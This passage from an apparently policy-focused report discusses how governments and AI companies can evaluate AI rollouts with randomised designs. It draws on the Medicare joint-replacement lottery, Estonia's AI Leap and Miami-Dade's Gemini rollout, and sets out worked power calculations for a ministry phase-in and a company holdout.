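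The United States went further in 2016, when Medicare changed how it paid for hip and knee replacements. It chose 67 metropolitan areas by lottery and made hospitals there responsible for the cost of each operation and the following 90 days of care. Most hospitals in the chosen areas had to take part. They could earn a bonus if their patients cost less than a target, and could eventually have to pay Medicare back if their patients cost more. The lottery gave better odds of selection to areas with high past spending, where the reform might do most good. Over the first two years, spending per operation, before bonuses, fell by about 3% more in the chosen areas than in the others, and complications did not noticeably increase.

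The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave the government the power to do this. The act allows it to test new ways of paying for care and to confine a test to certain areas, and requires it to evaluate each test. So officials did not need to persuade hundreds of hospitals to volunteer, and the result applied to reluctant hospitals as well as keen ones.

A legal power to randomise is much less useful if a later government can end the experiment halfway through. In 2018 Medicare made the scheme voluntary in about half of the areas, and most of the hospitals there left. Those that stayed had chosen to, so a simple comparison between them and other hospitals would have had selection bias.

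Medicare could also set the terms because it was paying the hospitals. A public insurer could likewise pay for AI-assisted scans in randomly chosen areas first, and an education ministry could license an AI tutor district by district. Neither could make a company delay a chatbot offered directly to the public. A government would need a law covering releases to do that.

A public buyer without such a law can write requirements into the contract, such as control over the order of access and the right to publish results. One specialist in the study by Paskov and colleagues said that contracts can secure publishing rights, but the researchers add that this depends on which side needs the other more. A national ministry can probably insist on such terms, while a single school district may have to accept the vendor's.

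### Two large school rollouts

Estonia launched AI Leap in 2025. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study on a website for public servants, the program covered all 154 upper secondary schools in its first year, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Students get an app based on ChatGPT that asks them questions before it helps, rather than writing their essays for them. Estonia chose national coverage over a small set of volunteer schools so that every student would have the same access.

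Estonia planned an evaluation from the start. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, which helped build the app, and the results were due in 2026. Apolitical does not explain what the trial randomises. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* says only that the trial is helping to validate new measures of learning. Since the programme covers every school, probably no group of schools will go without the app for long. The trial may instead randomise the timing, the app's features or the guidance that students receive. It's therefore unclear whether the trial can show what students would have learned without the app.

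Equal access did not rule out a phase-in. Students had to wait until late January 2026 anyway, because the law did not allow schools to use AI apps in formal teaching until it was amended in December. If a random half of the schools had started in January and the rest in April, every student would have had the app before the summer. The comparison would still have been with ordinary chatbots, which 64% to 90% of students were already using.

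Low take-up gives the programme another chance to run a randomised comparison. By March, 7,700 students had activated an account and just under half of them used it each week, or fewer than one in five of all 20,000 students. The programme could randomly choose schools or classes to receive extra encouragement and compare their results with the rest. It could also randomise new entrants. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* describes plans for another 38,000 students, in vocational schools and the new tenth grade, to join in the second year.

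Estonia is more cautious with younger children. The programme's chief operations officer told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools (reported in the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). The study can therefore inform that decision, although an app that helps 16-year-olds may not help eight-year-olds.

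The Miami-Dade school district in Florida gave Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), a blog post from an American education non-profit, describes the rollout without mentioning any comparison group. Comparing Miami's students with those in New York and Los Angeles, which have moved to restrict AI in classrooms, would be a weak test of Gemini's effects, because the three cities differ in many other ways and students in all of them can use chatbots at home. A lottery to decide which Miami high schools got Gemini would have allowed a much better comparison.

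Accelerate has commissioned evaluations of other AI tools, covering about 21,000 students in fourteen states. They compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not. This is far better than counting logins, but the users, like the volunteers who tried AI scribes in Chicago, may have been more motivated, in ways that no school recorded. Accelerate has promised to publish a summary of every study, including those with disappointing results.

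Districts that want to rely on other people's research still have few relevant studies. Walker and colleagues count 52 papers, up from 20 in their previous review, in March 2026. Most are randomised trials, but most of the new ones took place in universities and colleges. Only five of the 28 new studies of student tools were in American schools.

### Who gains from not knowing

A vendor that charges per licence or per query earns the same whether or not its system helps anyone. Rising usage helps its sales, while a trial might lose it the contract. Vendors that expect a good result have a reason to take part, and all the companies in Accelerate's studies agreed to be measured before they knew the results. But the vendors that volunteer probably have better products than those that don't.

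Paying for results instead of usage solves this only if someone measures the results against a comparison group. Otherwise, a ministry that pays the vendor for every extra case will also pay for improvements that would have happened without the tool.

Ministers have a similar problem once they have announced a success. Campbell described it in 1969, contrasting officials who have staked their reputation on one reform with officials who commit only to solving the problem it addresses. A minister who has promised that an AI assistant will shorten queues has good reason to avoid a trial, whereas one who has promised only shorter queues can try something else if the assistant fails.

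It therefore helps to decide how to evaluate the system before the announcement. Voisey and colleagues advise teams to agree beforehand what evidence would lead them to continue, change or stop. According to the UK Civil Service, the updated Magenta Book also recommends registering evaluation plans in advance. If a department has said publicly that its main measure is the number of cases closed, it can't easily switch to counting logins when that number is disappointing.

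AI companies decide when a model comes out, who gets it first and how long the old one stays available. A company that makes some customers wait may lose them to a competitor, so it has a reason to release to everyone at once. Companies also control much of the data. In Estonia, OpenAI helped build the app and is a partner in the trial. Its involvement is hard to avoid when the researchers want to analyse students' chats. The two universities provide some independence, and publishing the full plan before the results would provide more.

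### Who runs and pays for the trials

AI-related trials are on track to make up one in five trials in the two registries CGD examined, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. Governments are involved in 10.7% of the AI-related trials in the larger registry, compared with 14.1% of all its trials. Including unclear cases raises these figures to 11.6% and 15.9%.

The gap does not necessarily mean that governments are avoiding AI trials. A larger share of AI trials concern firms, which often need no government partner. Both registries also mainly serve economists, so many medical trials in public hospitals are missing. But Hanney and colleagues argue that governments seldom adopt or expand projects unless they were involved from the start. If they are right, many of these AI trials will have little influence on national rollouts.

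Research money is becoming easier to find, though mostly for purposes other than testing AI systems. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects. The fund has five priorities: AI in the workplace, help for people who have to change jobs, income support, giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth, and public investment. Only the first includes experiments that randomise AI systems among firms or teams, although the last includes pilots of AI-enabled public services such as legal aid. Most of the fund would therefore go to testing responses to AI, such as retraining or basic income.

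Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund will probably support between 7 and 40 projects. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million. A ministry that already records its cases could randomise its rollout waves for much less than that, since the main cost is an analyst's time. Anthropic accepts proposals from universities, research institutes and non-profits, so a ministry would need to apply with one of these as a partner. One university could propose to evaluate similar AI assistants in several ministries at once. That project would be large enough for the fund and would show whether the effect is the same in each ministry.

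## A worked rollout plan for a ministry and for an AI provider

The organisations and numbers in both plans are invented. In the first, a ministry gives an AI assistant to 120 offices, each with 50 officials who decide benefit applications. The ministry's trainers can prepare 30 offices a quarter, so the offices start using it in four waves, three months apart. In the second, an AI company releases a new feature to 10 million users.

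The ministry has to make most of its decisions before the launch. The UK Government's guidance on evaluating AI includes an invented case in which the evaluators start too late. Three hundred medical practices volunteer to try an AI monitoring system for lung patients, every practice in England gets it a year later, and the evaluators start a year after that. By then they can only compare the volunteers with similar-looking practices, using whatever data the health service had recorded.

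### What the ministry measures

The ministry needs an outcome that will help it decide whether to renew its licences. It chooses the number of applications each official decides per week, which its case system already records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing a single main outcome in advance, because researchers who measure many can be tempted to report whichever looks best. Its 33 guidelines adapt practice from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

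The ministry also needs to measure mistakes, since officials could decide faster by being less careful. Every month, specialists recheck 20 random decisions from each office without knowing which offices have the assistant. The ministry then calculates errors as a share of all decisions.

Another invented case in the UK guidance shows why that detail matters. Grant officers with an AI fraud detector reject 10% of 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the guidance concludes that the AI did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applicants. But officers with the AI reject twice as many applicants. If appeals overturn 4% of rejections, 80 applicants are wrongly rejected with the AI and 40 without it, so an applicant's risk of wrongful rejection is twice as high with the AI.

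The ministry next collects baseline data. The case system can supply a year of weekly counts at almost no cost. HM Treasury points out that early planning makes data collection cheaper, because a department can build it into how it delivers the programme. The ministry also surveys staff about the AI tools they already use, and does so before the draw because people who know they will have to wait may answer differently.

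Each official gets one ID number, used in the case system, the licence records and the survey. Kelly and colleagues advise testing such links on pilot data, because a faulty link can attach one person's results to another. Officials who later transfer still count under the office where they worked on the day of the draw.

### How small an effect the ministry can detect

The ministry draws lots among offices, because colleagues would share the assistant if only some of them had it. This costs precision, because officials in one office have the same manager and similar applicants. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity multiplies the number of people a study needs. With $m$ people per office and an intracluster correlation of $\rho$, it is

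$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+49\times 0.05 = 3.45$$

The 0.05 is a guess, but a real ministry could calculate it from last year's records. With this value, the 3,000 officials in 60 offices provide about as much information as 870 unrelated people.

Once the second wave has started, 60 offices have the assistant and 60 are waiting. The standard error of the difference between them, in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, is

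$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 3.45}{60\times 50}}\approx 0.048$$

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times this standard error, or about 0.13 SD. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a significance threshold of 5%, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. If officials decide 20 applications a week on average, with a standard deviation of 6, then 0.13 SD is about 0.8 applications a week, or 4% of the average.

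| Offices with the assistant | Offices without it | Minimum detectable effect | Applications per official per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 0.16 SD | 0.9 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.13 SD | 0.8 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.16 SD | 0.9 |
| 114 | 6 | 0.31 SD | 1.8 |

In the last row, the ministry launches almost everywhere and holds back only 6 offices, as a minister who wants a fast rollout might propose. The ministry could then reliably detect only gains of about 9% or more, and one unusual office among the six could distort the result.

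More staff per office would hardly help. With 60 offices on each side and 500 people in each office instead of 50, the minimum detectable effect would still be 0.12 SD. For the same reason, the ministry loses fairly little by measuring fewer people. If it asked experts to rate the work of just 10 officials in every office, it could detect 0.19 SD at a fifth of the cost.

Baseline data help more. If an office's average output before the launch correlates at 0.7 with its later output, adjusting for it lowers the 0.13 to about 0.10. Using all the waves together helps further. Under the standard stepped-wedge model of Hussey and Hughes, five quarters of data would lower the figure to about 0.06, but only if the gaps between offices stay constant and the assistant has its full effect from the first day. The ministry would be unwise to count on either. NIH, the American health research agency,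 offers a sample-size calculator for stepped-wedge trials.

According to J-PAL, the hardest part of such calculations is choosing a reasonable minimum detectable effect. The ministry can base its choice on what the assistant costs. If licences and training cost 3% of the officials' pay, the assistant has to raise output by about 3% to pay for itself, which is 0.6 applications a week, or 0.10 SD. With the baseline adjustment, the trial is just big enough to detect an effect of that size.

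Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, with p-values below 0.005. This would raise the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.65 and the minimum detectable effect from 0.13 to 0.18 SD. They allow a looser threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. The ministry has 3,000 by headcount but only the equivalent of 870, so it is unclear whether its study would qualify. The usual 5% threshold seems reasonable for a decision about licences, because wrongly dropping a useful assistant would also do harm.

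### The draw, the dates and the version log

To set the rollout order, the ministry sorts its offices into 30 groups of four that are similar in region and past output, then randomly assigns one office from each group to each wave. It records the software and the seed (the number that starts the random generator) so that anyone can check the draw by repeating it.

The waves start in January, April, July and October. The three-month gap gives staff about a month to learn the assistant and leaves two months of more settled records before the next wave. From July to September, the ministry can compare the first wave, which has then used the assistant for six to nine months, with the last, which has not yet started. With only 30 offices in each wave, that comparison can detect an effect of about 0.19 SD. If the waves were a month apart, the rollout would finish by April, but no comparison would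 cover more than three months of use.

Before January, a few offices outside the 120 try the assistant. *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*, from the social-programme evaluator IDinsight, recommends starting an impact evaluation only when the model and the product around it work as intended and users show early signs of changing their behaviour. IDinsight expects the model to keep changing after that.

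The ministry therefore keeps a version log. Each entry records the date, the model, any change to the assistant's standing instructions, safety filters or connected databases, and which offices received the version. Paskov and colleagues found that changes to any of these components can affect a study and often go unannounced, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice of them. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) recommends labelling versions and agreeing with the engineers how to update the product without spoiling the comparison. At a minimum, it calls for one frozen version or a small number of versions.

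The ministry can also look for unannounced changes itself. The playbook advises developers to build a set of at least 30 to 50 typical queries with ideal answers and to test a system on it before release. If the ministry runs the same queries every Monday and stores the answers, a sudden shift in the answers will show that something has changed.

The log helps separate the effect of a new model from the effect of staff learning to use the assistant. Suppose output jumps in mid-May in both the first wave, which has had the assistant for over four months, and the second, which has had it for six weeks. If output doesn't jump in offices still waiting for the assistant, and the log records a new model that week, the new model is the likely cause. Learning would have raised output in the two waves at different dates.

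After October every office has the assistant. The ministry can still test an upgrade by leaving a random half of the offices on the old version for a few weeks. IDinsight suggests adding the gains from such tests to the original estimate, on the strong assumption that they add up. It recommends a new evaluation against a group without the product once the product, its users or its alternatives have changed substantially. By then the ministry's staff may refuse to give up the assistant, as developers in METR's study did, so the first evaluation may be the ministry's only good chance to compare offices with and without the assistant.

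### Analysis, harm and publication

The ministry writes its analysis plan before the first wave starts. The main analysis compares offices by the start dates they drew, whether or not their staff log in. It accounts for people in the same office being similar and estimates the effect separately for each length of use.

The plan also names the few subgroups that the ministry will compare. Kelly and colleagues warn that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing whether it exists. If half the offices are urban and half rural, the ministry could detect a difference between the urban and rural effects only if it were about 0.27 SD or larger.

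Some officials in the waiting group will use chatbots anyway. Specialists told Paskov and colleagues about "amnesty" periods after a study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Some researchers then exclude the people who admit it. The ministry should keep them in the comparison and report how many there were, because excluding the keenest members of the waiting group would bias the results.

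Kelly and colleagues recommend listing possible harms in advance and measuring them the same way in both groups. For problems with the study itself, such as many people dropping out, they recommend numerical thresholds that trigger a review, a pause or a halt. The ministry can also set such a threshold for harm. Suppose 4% of decisions normally contain a serious error, and by the end of March specialists have rechecked 1,800 decisions from the first wave and 5,400 from waiting offices. If errors are only slightly correlated within offices (an intracluster correlation of 0.01), the standard error of the difference in error rates between the two groups is about 0.7 percentage points.

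The ministry considers an increase of 2 points unacceptable, so it should pause the rollout if the measured difference exceeds 1 point. If the assistant really adds 2 points, the measured difference will fall below 2 about half the time by chance, but it will exceed 1 about 93% of the time. If the assistant does no harm, this threshold will still trigger a pause about 7% of the time, which is acceptable if a pause only means two weeks of closer checks. A single severe incident, such as a leak of applicants' data, should halt the rollout whatever the measured difference.

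Kelly and colleagues also list slower harms, such as losing skills and relying too much on the AI. In September, the ministry can test for lost skill by giving ten officials from each first-wave and last-wave office the same practice cases to decide without the assistant. If the first-wave officials do worse, they have probably become less able to work alone.

The ministry registers its plan and announces a publication date before it knows the results. In Britain it could use the Evaluation Registry, a website the Evaluation Task Force launched for evaluations from across government. It should publish the version log and the intracluster correlation alongside the results, so that the next ministry can calculate its sample size from a measured figure instead of guessing 0.05.

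### A provider with 10 million users

The AI company is adding a tutoring mode to its chatbot and holds it back from a random 1% of its 10 million users. The lottery is among individuals, so there is no design effect, and the minimum detectable effect is

$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{100{,}000}+\frac{1}{9{,}900{,}000}}\approx 0.009\ \text{SD}$$

That is about a fifteenth of the smallest effect the ministry can detect, even though the company holds back a much smaller share of people. Precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, which here is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 people.

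This precision applies only to outcomes that the company knows for every user, and its logs record only what people do inside the product. Microsoft, for example, measures how quickly the first words of an AI answer appear, how many requests the model handles per second, and how useful the product is to its users. Exam results, illnesses and wages occur outside the product, and most users never mention them to a chatbot. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* therefore warns that engagement and technical data alone cannot show whether a product improves learning, health or income.

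The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* describes how Digital Green used logs to improve FarmerChat, its AI adviser for about 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Dropping a lengthy registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. Users who opened visual stories also had longer sessions, but longer sessions could mean confusion as easily as interest. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice, but this doesn't show whether their harvests improved. Digital Green is now running randomised trials with outside researchers to find out.

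A company can get such outcomes by surveying people who agree to take part. If it surveys the held-back 1% after the release and 2% of them reply, it has 2,000 answers from that group and can at best detect an effect of about 0.06 SD. People who like the new tutor may also be more willing to reply than people who never saw it.

Recruiting people before the release avoids the second problem and is more precise. The company could invite a million users, get consent and a baseline test from the 2% who accept, and then randomly split those 20,000 into two groups of 10,000. It could then detect an effect of about 0.04 SD. The study *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* used a similar design, assigning consenting users with equal probability to a changed or an unchanged feed. The participants used Facebook more than most people do, so the researchers weighted the answers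 to represent adult users in general.

Low take-up makes the tutor's effect harder to detect. If only 20% of participants with access to the tutor use it, it would have to raise their scores by 0.20 SD to produce an average difference of 0.04 SD. The company could instead recruit people who already ask its chatbot for help with coursework, since more of them would probably use the tutor.

Official records can supply outcomes without a second survey. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that Facebook messages encouraging people to vote increased voting in 2012, as they had in 2010. The researchers measured this with public voting records, so they didn't have to rely on people's own accounts. Exam results and earnings are usually confidential, so the company would need users' consent and the help of an exam board or tax authority. The company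 could send that body a list of consenting users and their groups and receive only group averages in return, so it would never see anyone's earnings.

Records also cover people who have stopped using the chatbot, which matters because held-back users may switch to a rival. If the tutor raises exam scores by 0.10 SD and 40% of the held-back students find an equally good tutor elsewhere, the two groups will differ by only 0.06 SD. As with civil servants' private use of chatbots, this difference measures what the release adds to the tools people already have. The company should ask both groups which other products they use.

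Switching between chatbots can make a useless feature look valuable in the company's own logs. If students who used to study with a rival's chatbot now study the same number of hours with this one, their recorded study time rises even though they are learning no more. The company should also try to follow up everyone in the original draw, since the held-back students who leave for a rival are probably the ones who most wanted a tutor.

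When final outcomes take years, the company may have to rely on earlier signs. The playbook suggests a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict the final outcome. For example, students who solved more practice problems in an earlier trial may have done better in exams. But if a new version gives away the answers, students will get through more problems and learn less, so the index will rise while exam scores fall. IDinsight therefore advises first checking such measures against final outcomes in a full evaluation, then using them mainly to judge whether a change helps or harms.

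### Choosing a design

The ministry could use a phase-in because its trainers were busy, and the company could use a holdout because its feature was new. The table gives a starting point for other circumstances. Where everyone already has access, "launch" means the day the prompts go out or the next version arrives.

| Circumstances | Design | Main assumption | What to fix before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
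| Limited capacity, such as few trainers or licences | Randomised phase-in, or a stepped wedge with several waves | Waiting units work as they would have without the rollout, and the system does not affect them | The list of units, the random order, the dates and the baseline data |
| A priority score decides who gets the system | Regression discontinuity, ideally with a lottery near the cut-off | Without the system, outcomes would change smoothly with the score at the cut-off | The formula, the cut-off, and a record of every score with its time |
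| Only a few regions can start | Synthetic control with deliberately chosen pilot regions | The weighted comparison regions would have kept matching the pilot regions | The pilot regions, the weights, and several past months set aside for testing |
| Everyone already has access | Encouragement design | The prompt affects outcomes only by changing use | Who gets the prompt, its wording, and how to measure use |
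| Everyone already has access, and a new version is coming | Random holdout on the old version | The old version stays the same, and people in the holdout do not get the new one elsewhere | The holdout list, its end date, and the provider's promise to keep the old version running |
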